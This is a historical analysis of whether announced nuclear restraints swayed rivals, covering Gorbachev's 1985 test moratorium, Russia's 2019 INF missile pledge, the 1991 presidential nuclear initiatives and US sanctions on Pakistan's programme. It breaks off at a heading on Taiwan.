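Reagan's officials remembered the moratorium that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had initiated in 1958, before abruptly resuming testing in 1961. In a December 1985 statement, the White House recalled that the Soviets had then set off some 40 explosions within several weeks, and called this the most intensive test series in history (Reagan Library, 1985). Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that many in the administration were determined "never to be taken in again".

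They also suspected that Gorbachev was giving up very little. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, made the same charge in *The Nuclear Test Resolution*. Moscow could have answered it by saying how many tests it had cancelled, but the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet general staff declined to say when asked.

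The totals give some support to the suspicion that Moscow rushed to finish tests before the halt. Van der Vink and Paine count 61 Soviet explosions from 1984 to 1987, one fewer than the American total, although the Soviet Union conducted none in 19 of the 48 months. It therefore averaged about 2.1 explosions a month when it was testing, against 1.3 for the United States. This doesn't prove that Moscow rushed, because the count doesn't separate the tests before the halt from those after it. But the halt probably reduced the number of Soviet tests by less than its length suggests.

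The two countries were also at different stages of building weapons. Since 1981 the United States had been reviving the B-1 bomber, preparing to deploy the MX missile and putting nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union had started its own round of modernisation in the late 1970s and was slowing down. A joint halt would have interrupted the American programme partway through. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reports that Reagan said the United States would join a permanent ban only after it could match Moscow militarily, and that a White House spokesman said the president was not proposing anything new.

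Some officials thought Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. They may have been partly right. A Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on nuclear tests could hold back American work on directed energy weapons, such as lasers, and on weapons in space. But the paper came a year after the moratorium began, so it is weak evidence of why Gorbachev started it.

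The Reagan administration also raised the problem of verification. Two treaties, signed in 1974 and 1976 but still unratified, limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken this limit, and asked how anyone could trust the Soviets to observe a complete halt.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the accusation came largely from a measuring error. Analysts estimate the size of an underground explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, and the American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet sites weakens them less, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. American analysts corrected for the difference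 from 1977, but only by about half as much as the seismic data implied.

Defence officials also told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of giving a reading of 150 or lower, and a government planning to cheat could not know which way the error would go. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that ran its own monitoring project in the Soviet Union, so neither was a neutral observer. Their point about the measurements is still convincing, though it doesn't fully answer the worry about a moratorium, because verifying a complete halt also means detecting small or disguised explosions.

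Finally, the Americans disliked the way Gorbachev made his offer. He wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and announced the offer publicly the next day. One official called it a "grandstand call", and Matlock later said this was how Moscow usually behaved when it expected no agreement. Gorbachev was also new in office, and most of Reagan's officials hardly knew him.

This complaint is weaker than it looks, because Gorbachev had already proposed a joint moratorium in a private letter of 10 June. Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance the letter did not "contain anything particularly new". It was still unanswered on 18 July, according to Matlock's *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (1985). Moscow had also publicly suggested that spring that a halt could begin on 6 August, though the Los Angeles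 Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that it was unclear whether the Soviets would stop alone. American officials could not have known that Gorbachev would stop testing first, but the idea of a joint halt should not have surprised them.

The Americans were also trying to win over the public. Before 18 July, they had already begun preparing an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. When Gorbachev's letter arrived, they hurried the invitation out so that they could announce it first. Georgy Kornienko of the Soviet foreign ministry asked why Soviet experts should "consecrate" American tests with their presence. In September Gorbachev told Reagan that testing in front of observers would still be an arms race.

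### What happened when Gorbachev met the objections

Some of these reasons would have defeated any offer of a moratorium, while others applied only to this one. Over the next year Gorbachev dealt with several of the objections, which helps to distinguish the two kinds.

On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. This offer met the American complaint about verification, at least in principle. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, suddenly began to listen. But the United States still refused to join. A White House statement of 19 December said that the country would have to test for as long as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Reagan repeated this four days later in a directive on how to answer Gorbachev's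 letter.

In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council install three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The next year members of Congress proposed that an American government agency install twelve more across the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

The suspicion that Moscow had merely finished its tests for the year also became less plausible as the halt grew from five months to nineteen. Yet in August 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, the State Department still said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests".

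Reagan's officials wanted to keep testing because they had new weapons to finish and old ones to check, and because they did not want to limit research on missile defence. These reasons were decisive, and they had nothing to do with how Gorbachev made his offer. The manner of his announcement, the timing of the Soviet tests and his unfamiliarity made the refusal easier and ruder. The memory of 1961 falls between these two groups of reasons, since it counted against any Soviet promise without inspectors but not against a treaty that provided for them.

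The United States would probably have refused a better-prepared offer too, though more politely. The White House called a complete test ban a long-term objective, but only after deep cuts in weapons, much better verification, a fairer balance of conventional forces, and less need for nuclear deterrence. No moratorium could have met those conditions. A different president might have set easier ones, since Jimmy Carter had tried to negotiate a complete ban.

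Gorbachev had done much of what Osgood's GRIT procedure recommends, but reassurance removes only one motive for a weapons programme, the fear of what the rival is building. American officials who trusted him completely would still have wanted to test their new warheads to find out whether they worked.

### Did the moratorium work later?

Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that the moratorium produced no joint halt, but they think it helped revive discussion of test limits and prepared the way for later agreements. Soviet and American experts met to discuss testing from 1986, the two countries measured each other's explosions in 1988, the old treaties came into force in 1990, and by October 1992 both sides had stopped testing. This sequence suggests a link, but how much the moratorium contributed is a separate question for each step.

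The expert talks are the development most plausibly attributed to the Soviet moratorium. The two sides met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and there is evidence that the moratorium had prompted American officials to consider something similar. In mid-August 1985 Reagan approved an internal search for other steps on test limits. The Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence* folder contains a draft reply to Gorbachev proposing that each leader name a representative for confidential talks. A covering memo said that the Soviet letter contained an unacceptable proposal but gave Reagan "an opening", and that the American public position would be stronger if Gorbachev refused to talk.

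The folder doesn't show whether Reagan sent the reply or why the talks began eleven months later. At the United Nations in September 1984, well before the moratorium, Reagan had also proposed mutual visits to test sites. Gorbachev's halt probably hastened talks that Reagan already wanted on verifying tests, not ending them.

The 1988 measurements, which the two governments called the Joint Verification Experiment, resulted even more directly from American wishes. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on them at their Washington summit in December 1987 to help verify existing treaties, according to the Reagan Library (1988). Each country exploded a bomb at its own site, in August and September, while the other's scientists measured it. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion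 from how fast the cable shortened. They had to know of a test in advance to use this method, so it could not have detected secret tests or policed a ban.

A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in November 1990 that after the moratorium failed, Soviet negotiators mainly wanted "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, because they hoped for agreements on strategic and conventional weapons. If he was right, the moratorium's failure helped persuade Moscow to accept the American agenda. This account comes from one interview, given years later to an opponent of testing, but the official had no obvious reason to invent something so unflattering to his own side.

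In the experiment, CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismographs, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, matched the planned yield of 140 kilotons.

The Senate approved the treaties unanimously in September 1990, and they came into force in December. They were clearly connected with the experiment, which the two governments had designed to make them verifiable. Their connection with the moratorium is much weaker, because Nixon and Ford had signed them in the 1970s and both countries said that they were already observing them.

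Ratification did not bring the end of testing much closer either. The Soviet and American governments had agreed to negotiate further limits afterwards, with the ultimate goal of ending testing completely, according to a paper in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. But the Bush administration told the Senate that it would need an undefined period to implement the treaties before it considered anything more. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear policy, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban in the government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. Tests could continue while negotiators spent time on a method that was irrelevant to a ban. Some American officials valued the agreements as a way to avoid a ban, so it is odd to credit Gorbachev's moratorium with producing them.

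The Soviet halt of October 1991 owed more to an accident. In February 1989 two underground tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and a cloud drifted over a nearby town. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called a protest meeting in the Kazakh capital, and 5,000 people came at two days' notice. The last test in Kazakhstan took place in October 1989. Moscow planned to move testing to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, but Boris Yeltsin, then rising to lead Russia, campaigned against that too. The Soviet Union carried out its last test there on 24 October 1990, and Kazakhstan closed its site in August 1991.

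On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium on nuclear tests as part of his answer to George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had by then not tested for almost a year. Van der Vink and Paine do not connect this moratorium with the one of 1985, and in any case a second Soviet moratorium would not show that the first had influenced the Americans.

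The American moratorium came from Congress. Bush tried to prevent it in July 1992 by limiting tests to six a year, but in September Congress passed a law that suspended testing until July 1993. The law allowed at most 15 tests after that and banned testing after 1996 unless another country was still testing. By then France and Russia had stopped, and France had urged the United States to follow. The exception in the law shows that legislators cared what other countries did, so the halts of 1991 and 1992 may well have influenced them. The collapse of the Soviet Union also made new American warheads seem less necessary, and would have done so regardless of what Gorbachev announced in 1985.

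If the 1985 moratorium affected the law, it was most likely through Congress. The Heritage Foundation complained at the time that Gorbachev's announcement had encouraged the arms control lobby, which wanted a resolution in favour of a complete test ban. Goldstein and Freeman, two political scientists whom Bidgood and Revill cite, found that the initiative improved the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and a few of Reagan's officials. Gorbachev probably intended this, as FBIS (1986), the American government's monitor of foreign broadcasts, thought he had aimed his August 1986 extension mainly at Reagan's Western critics. The moratorium may have encouraged supporters of a ban in Congress for years. But van der Vink and Paine, who would have been glad to credit Gorbachev, do not say that it led to the law seven years later, and the only evidence that it did is the order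 of events.

The clearest case of one side responding to the other came after both had stopped testing, when each halt gave the other government a reason to continue its own. In February 1992 Yeltsin had quietly ordered preparations for two to four Arctic tests in case the moratorium ended. On 13 October, in response to the new American law, Russia's defence minister said that any tests would not resume before mid-1993, when the American suspension would run out.

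### Russia's offer on intermediate-range missiles

Russia offered a similar restriction in 2019. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. The next day Russia offered not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

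The United States and its NATO allies said that Russia had already deployed a cruise missile, the 9M729, that breached the INF Treaty. If so, Russia was offering to stop after getting ahead, much as Reagan thought Gorbachev had. Russia denied the charge. Before making the offer, it had displayed the missile for foreign officials, but most NATO governments seem to have ignored the event. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had not deployed the missile in its European regions and offered mutual inspections. This answered only part of the charge, because it left out Asian Russia, and Russia can move the launchers by road.

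As evidence that the pledge slowed deployments, Stefanovich writes that Russia deployed no such missiles on "any meaningful scale" before it dropped the pledge in August 2025. That wording is compatible with Russia having fielded a few battalions of the 9M729. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, in combat in November 2024, but Stefanovich counts that as a test launch and dates the missile's deployment, in Belarus, to December 2025.

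Russia deployed the new missile within five months of the pledge's end. The pledge may have been holding Russia back, but the timing is equally consistent with Russia having lacked the industrial capacity to deploy sooner. Russia may have kept its promise while it had little to deploy, then dropped it when the missile was nearly ready.

The effect on the United States is easier to judge, because the American programme expanded while the Russian pledge was in force. According to Stefanovich, Washington showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022. In the meantime it developed and tested ground-launched missiles of the same ranges, deployed some temporarily and created an army unit, the Multi-Domain Task Force, as part of the same effort. He cites no American plan shelved because of the pledge.

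## The American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. These weapons, also called tactical or theatre weapons, include artillery shells, mines and missiles for use on or near a battlefield. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced a similar Soviet withdrawal. Boris Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's pledges for Russia in January 1992, a day after Bush announced further American measures. Diplomats call the exchange the presidential nuclear initiatives.

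NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, credits the initiatives with taking perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals to date. The initiatives are among the strongest candidates for announced restrictions that influenced a rival.

### The two lists

Both presidents' announcements also covered long-range weapons, which the two countries had just limited in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991. The table follows Bidgood and Revill's lists.

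| Subject | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched short-range weapons | Eliminate all | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles |
| Air defence warheads | No pledge | Move to central bases and eliminate some |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest |
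| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
| Intercontinental missiles | Take those due to go under START off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| Intercontinental missiles on rails | Cancel the mobile Peacekeeper | Stop modernising them, add no launchers, keep them at base |
| Small mobile intercontinental missile | Cancel | Cancel |
| Short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a new one and its version for tactical aircraft | Cancel a modified one |
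| Command of long-range forces | Unify | Unify |
| Missile submarines | No pledge | Decommission three more |
| Nuclear tests | No pledge | Stop for a year |

Gorbachev also promised to go down to 5,000 long-range warheads, where START allowed 6,000.

Most of the short-range weapons were already in service, so withdrawing them reduced arsenals but did not stop a programme. The running programmes were the missiles still in development, and the two sides made almost the same cuts to these. Each ended work on a rail-based missile, a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for its bombers.

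Gorbachev did not do everything Bush asked. Bush wanted all mobile missiles kept in their garrisons, but Gorbachev promised this only for those on rails. He also did not agree to stop developing intercontinental missiles with several warheads, or to limit modernisation to one type of single-warhead missile.

It is also unclear how active the cancelled Soviet projects were. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on the work of Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, write that the Soviet Union seems to have had no new strategic missiles in development in 1991. That seems to conflict with the cancellation of a small mobile missile, unless the project was already dormant. The Soviet Union had a larger road-mobile missile, the Topol, in service, and Russia later deployed a successor. Gorbachev therefore ended some projects without giving up mobile missiles, which falls short of a reversal.

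Bush was mostly giving up weapons that his armed forces no longer wanted. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles from its surface ships, and the United States had dropped plans for new tactical missiles and nuclear artillery shells before his announcement. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, privately called the cancelled missile for tactical aircraft "a terrible program". According to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go further than Bush and eliminate every short-range nuclear weapon at sea. Civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage, where they stayed until the Obama administration decided to retire them in 2010.

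The main resistance came from Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, who thought some of the forward-based weapons were essential for reassuring allies. But Bush also had a large budget deficit to reduce, and he was prepared to make the cuts even if the Soviet Union did not respond.

### The evidence that Gorbachev was answering Bush

On the morning of 27 September James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, contacted Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev. Collins then briefed Gorbachev in person and apparently left a written summary. Bush telephoned Gorbachev later that day. In the White House's *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the USSR* (1991), Gorbachev calls the plan a major initiative and tells Bush that he has already asked his defence and foreign ministries for a preliminary analysis. In a fuller White House transcript (1991), he adds one reservation,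 that Bush was acting unilaterally and calling on Moscow to consider its own step.

Gorbachev set up a group of ministers, generals and diplomats to work on the reply. Chernyaev wrote in his diary, which the National Security Archive has published, that he and two colleagues had spent two days preparing the text of Gorbachev's televised response to "Bush's initiative". This private note, made at the time by a man who helped to write the speech, is nearly conclusive evidence that Bush's announcement prompted Gorbachev's. It doesn't establish that Gorbachev would otherwise have kept the weapons.

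Chernyaev also recorded that many senior political and military officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and that they had to be persuaded. Bidgood and Revill infer that the prospect of saving money may have persuaded some of them. The need for persuasion supports the claim that Bush's announcement mattered, because it suggests that not everyone in Moscow already wanted these cuts.

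Gorbachev continued to compare the two efforts. On 29 October he gave Bush a progress report, which Chernyaev (1991) copied out in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*. According to the report, removing the weapons from the Soviet fleet would take eight or nine months, "as in the U S", and the Soviet work was larger in scope than the American work. Gorbachev would have had less reason to make these comparisons if he had decided on the cuts independently.

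Bidgood and Revill think Bush's personal involvement and the private briefing may have helped, and they advise governments to consult a rival privately before making a public announcement. But Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours' notice, less than Gorbachev had given Reagan before the 1985 test moratorium. Relations between the two governments had changed far more than the way they announced restrictions. By 1991 they had signed START, scrapped their intermediate-range missiles and jointly called for an arms embargo on Iraq.

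Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, compare Osgood's GRIT with two other strategies for inviting a matching step. In tit-for-tat, the initiator takes one step and waits. In conditional reciprocity, the initiator acts only if the rival takes a step that the initiator has specified. Bush combined elements of GRIT and conditional reciprocity by telling Gorbachev exactly what he wanted without making the American withdrawals depend on it. This suited Gorbachev, who could see which steps would please Washington and refuse the ones he disliked without losing the American cuts.

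### Moscow's other reasons

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but the civilian government lost control of the nuclear arsenal while it lasted. Bush said afterwards that he did not believe the risk of attack on America had risen, but that more could be done to keep the Soviet weapons safe. He began looking for new initiatives after the coup, so the coup is an obvious possible cause of both the American and Soviet withdrawals.

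Accounts differ on whether fears about control of the weapons also influenced the Soviet reply. Bidgood and Revill say this is not clear. Sokov and Potter call these fears "paramount", especially for the weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. They write that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a coalition of opposition groups with its own armed wing, had tried to seize nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet military had since begun removing short-range weapons from most of the republics. It had not finished when Bush spoke. Sokov was a Soviet diplomat at the time, so his account deserves some weight. Withdrawals that began before the announcement are better evidence than anyone's recollection of motives.

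The Soviet economy was also in crisis. On 16 October Vitaly Katayev, a senior Communist Party official for the defence industry, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11,033 million roubles. Bidgood and Revill call this a significant part of the military budget and convert it to $262.7 million. The conversion implies 42 roubles to the dollar, so the dollar figure reflects the collapse of the rouble more than the size of the cuts. Katayev wrote eleven days after Gorbachev's speech, so his estimate can't show that savings motivated it, although Soviet leaders would have known without the estimate that they were short of money.

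The Soviet Union was already cutting weapons production before Bush announced the American withdrawals. In 1989 Gorbachev announced that production would fall by nearly a fifth, and in 1991 the Pentagon reported that the largest reductions, close to 30%, were in theatre weapons. The Soviet Union had also completed its round of military modernisation, so it had fewer unfinished projects to protect than the United States had in 1985.

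Gorbachev also had a personal motive. A CIA paper of November 1991, summarised by World History Commons, a teaching website, attributed the speed and scope of his reply mainly to its American audience, because the coup had damaged his standing and he needed to reassert his leadership. Sokov and Potter also think he wanted to raise his standing with Bush. This motive is consistent with the claim that Bush's announcement caused the reply, and it helps explain how, because the announcement gave Gorbachev a chance to look like a statesman that he could not easily have created himself.

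Bush's withdrawal of nuclear weapons from ships drew on a proposal that Gorbachev had made two years earlier, at their Malta summit in 1989 (National Security Archive, 2016). This makes it less clear which leader was following the other.

### What Moscow would have done anyway

These explanations don't apply equally to every item. Moscow would almost certainly have kept bringing short-range weapons back from the outer republics, because it had already started and feared losing them.

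It would also have retired many of the 503 intercontinental missiles. According to an American assessment of 31 October, posted by The Black Vault as *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, Gorbachev was counting reductions since September 1990, and some of the missiles were already out of action. The test moratorium likewise only extended an existing pause.

Bush deserves more credit for the Soviet naval withdrawal than for any other part of the Soviet response. Fear of separatists doesn't explain it well, because much of the fleet was based in Russia. Gorbachev had wanted such a withdrawal since 1989, but only if the Americans took part, and in nearly two years he had not acted alone. When Bush announced that the United States would remove its naval weapons, Gorbachev did the same eight days later.

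The effect of Bush's announcement on the destruction of Soviet ground-launched warheads is harder to judge. Economic pressure and fear for the warheads' security gave Moscow good reasons to withdraw them, but it could have put them all in storage. Destroying them took years and used scarce money, and Gorbachev promised to do so right after Bush made the same promise. Without Bush's announcement, Moscow would probably have withdrawn at least some types without promising to destroy them. The announcement may also have brought forward, by months or years, cuts that a lack of money would eventually have forced.

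The matching American and Soviet lists of cancelled missile projects suggest that the Americans influenced which ones Gorbachev named, but they don't show that any of those projects had good prospects.

Gorbachev's advisers seriously considered scrapping all of the Soviet Union's nuclear bombers, which Bush had not asked for. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the defence minister and a former air force officer, rejected the idea. The episode suggests that some people in Moscow wanted deeper cuts for their own reasons, and that the armed services limited the cuts as much as Washington's offer did.

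On balance, Bush's announcement prompted Gorbachev's and made the Soviet cuts faster, wider and more public than they would otherwise have been. It worked because the Soviet Union already had strong reasons to cut these weapons.

### How far the two sides kept their pledges

In the paper he gave Bush, Gorbachev set deadlines for destroying the weapons he had promised to eliminate: 1995 for naval weapons, 1996 for air defence warheads, 1998 for mines, and 2000 for artillery shells and tactical missile warheads. The Soviet Union ceased to exist two months later. The CIA had doubted that he could carry out his plan and expected him to ask for American help. It calculated that carrying out the plan in full would destroy almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads, according to an extract on the website of the Center for History and New Media.

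Both countries finished later than planned. The United States had aimed to finish by 1998 but took until 2003, mainly because it could dismantle only a limited number of warheads a year. Russia said in 2004 that it had cut its stock of short-range warheads by 75% and had almost finished. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, head of the defence ministry department that guards the warheads, said that Russia had eliminated all those for ground-launched weapons. He added that the 75% cut was larger than the one Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised, which he put at 64%.

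Nobody outside Russia can check these percentages, because Moscow never published its starting total. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet warheads in 1991. With that total, the CIA's and Verkhovtsev's readings of the pledges differ by about 2,400 warheads. Sokov and Potter put the Russian total at about 5,000 in the early 2000s, including retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. An estimate from 2012 put the active stock at 1,000. Even if these estimates are far off, the reduction was very large.

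The two governments also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. The Americans took it to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. The Russians meant any site under Verkhovtsev's department, and some of these are at naval bases. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary.

Rose Gottemoeller had just left a senior nonproliferation post in the American energy department when she heard something similar from a Russian navy man. According to *Lopsided Arms Control* (Gottemoeller, 2000), he said the navy had removed the warheads but still judged captains by how well their crews could handle them. He didn't believe her when she said the Americans had ended such training. He couldn't see why a navy would change its procedures without a treaty, and he still didn't believe her when she explained that the reason was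 money. On the scale of outcomes, the Russian navy had suspended its short-range nuclear role, while the army had apparently lost most of its own.

In January 2001, American newspapers reported that Russia was moving tactical nuclear weapons back into Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. Poland called for international inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Offense, Defense, and Unilateralism in Strategic Arms Control*, the State Department replied that it inspected such sites only where an arms control agreement provided for inspections, and the 1991 initiatives did not.

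The lack of inspections was partly Washington's choice. In 1991 Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding, verified treaty on short-range weapons, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one. From 1997 Russia and NATO told each other by what percentage they had reduced these weapons, but they stopped doing so after the Kosovo war in 1999.

### The pledges today

In October 2004, after an American official complained that Russia had not entirely kept its word, the Russian foreign ministry described the initiatives as a gesture of goodwill, not an obligation. The reductions nevertheless seem to have continued. In February 2018 the ministry changed its tone again, saying that the initiatives were not legally binding but "remain fully relevant for us today".

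Russia's recent behaviour is hard to reconcile with that statement. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had sent its Soviet ones back to Russia in the early 1990s. In 2024 Russian crews of the Iskander, a ground-launched missile with a range of up to 500 kilometres, practised collecting and loading dummy nuclear warheads. Gorbachev had promised to eliminate all warheads for missiles of this kind, and Verkhovtsev said that Russia had done so. If Russia now has real nuclear warheads for the Iskander, it has either built new ones or never destroyed all the old ones.

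In recent years American officials have estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear warheads. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for 1991, but nobody has an independent count for 2025 or 2026, and no treaty limits the number. The United States has also begun to reverse part of Bush's withdrawals. In December 2023 Congress ordered the development of a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would return to sea a type of weapon that Bush had brought ashore.

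## American sanctions laws and the nuclear programmes of Pakistan and Taiwan

Starting in 1976, Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Taiwan already had programmes running by then. Pakistan continued its programme and tested a bomb in 1998. Taiwan gave in to American pressure in 1976 and 1977, restarted its programme in secret, and gave it up for good in 1988.

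Pakistan and Taiwan were not enemies of the United States, and both wanted American weapons and money, so they should have been easier to influence than a rival like the Soviet Union.

### The laws

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Many in Washington concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, would not by itself stop the next country. They worried most about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

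In June 1976 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington that barred most economic and military aid to any country that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting conditions, including international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. A year later Senator John Glenn's amendment tightened the rule on reprocessing and added a penalty for any additional country that exploded a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 limited American exports of reactors and fuel to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. A president could waive the ban on aid, but under the Symington amendment he had to tell Congress that he had reliable assurances that the country would not develop nuclear weapons.

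The Pressler amendment of 1985 applied only to Pakistan. Each year the president had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. Otherwise the aid and arms sales would stop. The amendment replaced stricter proposals that the Reagan administration could not have met, so it was also a way to keep aid flowing, though people remember it as a punishment.

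Before these laws, the United States had rarely punished anyone for seeking nuclear weapons, so a threat of punishment was not very believable. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that Congress made the threat credible by requiring penalties.

### Pakistan

In January 1972, Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered his scientists in Multan and asked them to build a nuclear bomb. A month earlier, Pakistan had lost a war with India and, with it, East Pakistan, where more than half its population lived. India's nuclear test in 1974 made the programme more urgent. The Symington amendment came more than four years after Bhutto's decision.

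| Date | American step | Pakistani programme |
|---|---|---|
| January 1972 | None | Bhutto decides to build a bomb |
| 1976 to 1977 | Congress passes the Symington and Glenn amendments | Pakistan orders a reprocessing plant from France and sets up a separate enrichment project |
| Late 1977 to 1978 | The Carter administration withholds aid, then restores it when France pulls out | The enrichment project produces its first enriched uranium |
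| April 1979 | Carter cuts off aid under the Symington amendment | Work continues on the enrichment plant at Kahuta |
| 1981 | Congress waives the ban and Reagan promises $3.2 billion over six years | Work continues |
| 1983 | Aid continues | Scientists test a bomb design without its nuclear core |
| 1985 | Congress passes the Pressler amendment | Pakistan is close to making weapons-grade uranium, or already making it |
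| October 1990 | George H. W. Bush does not certify, and aid stops | Pakistan has the parts for at least one bomb |
| May 1998 | The law requires sanctions for a test | Pakistan tests, after India |

In August 1976 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, offered Bhutto attack aircraft if he gave up the French reprocessing plant, and warned him that Congress would punish Pakistan if he didn't. Bhutto refused. The United States had more success with France, the supplier, which withdrew from the contract in 1978. American pressure had closed Pakistan's plutonium route to a bomb for the time being, but by then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, was pursuing another route by enriching uranium.

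The cut-off of April 1979 was a weak test of denial because it cost Pakistan tens of millions of dollars a year and did not last long. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. The Carter administration offered General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, $400 million. Zia called it "peanuts" and waited for the next president. Reagan could not truthfully give the assurances that the Symington amendment required, so Congress passed a special waiver.

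A longer cut-off might have worked better, but Zia gave no sign in 1979 that he was reconsidering. He knew he had other friends, including China, which reportedly gave Pakistan a tested bomb design a few years later.

In 1984 Reagan asked Zia to keep enrichment below 5%, far short of the roughly 90% used in weapons, and Zia agreed. Within about two years American intelligence had evidence that Pakistan had broken the promise. Reagan and then Bush nevertheless certified each year until 1989 that Pakistan did not possess a device. The wording of the Pressler amendment helped them, because a country could make every part of a bomb without possessing a device, as long as it left the parts unassembled. The amendment therefore discouraged Pakistan from assembling or testing a weapon but gave it little reason to stop making the parts.

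Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 President Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Pakistan lost more than half a billion dollars a year in aid, and the United States held back F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered and partly paid for. The penalty was serious, but Pakistan already had most of what it wanted.

The cut-off may have led Pakistan to suspend part of its programme. In February 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, publicly acknowledged that it had the components of at least one bomb, and said that it had frozen the production of weapons-grade uranium and bomb cores. If that was true, the freeze came soon after Pakistan lost its aid. But Pakistan had reportedly made a similar pause in 1989, before the cut-off, and resumed production during a crisis with India in 1990. It also kept the material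 it had already made, continued to acquire missiles, and built a reactor to produce plutonium.

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Bill Clinton telephoned Nawaz Sharif, the Pakistani prime minister, several times to ask him not to test in response, and offered to seek an end to the Pressler amendment and to settle the matter of the aircraft. Sharif also knew that American law, which Congress had tightened in 1994, made sanctions almost certain after a test. Pakistan tested on 28 May. The United States eased the resulting sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

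Pakistan is not known to have decided to give up its nuclear programme after any of the American steps. On the scale of outcomes, the programme counts as expansion, with a possible pause in one part of it in the early 1990s.

### Taiwan

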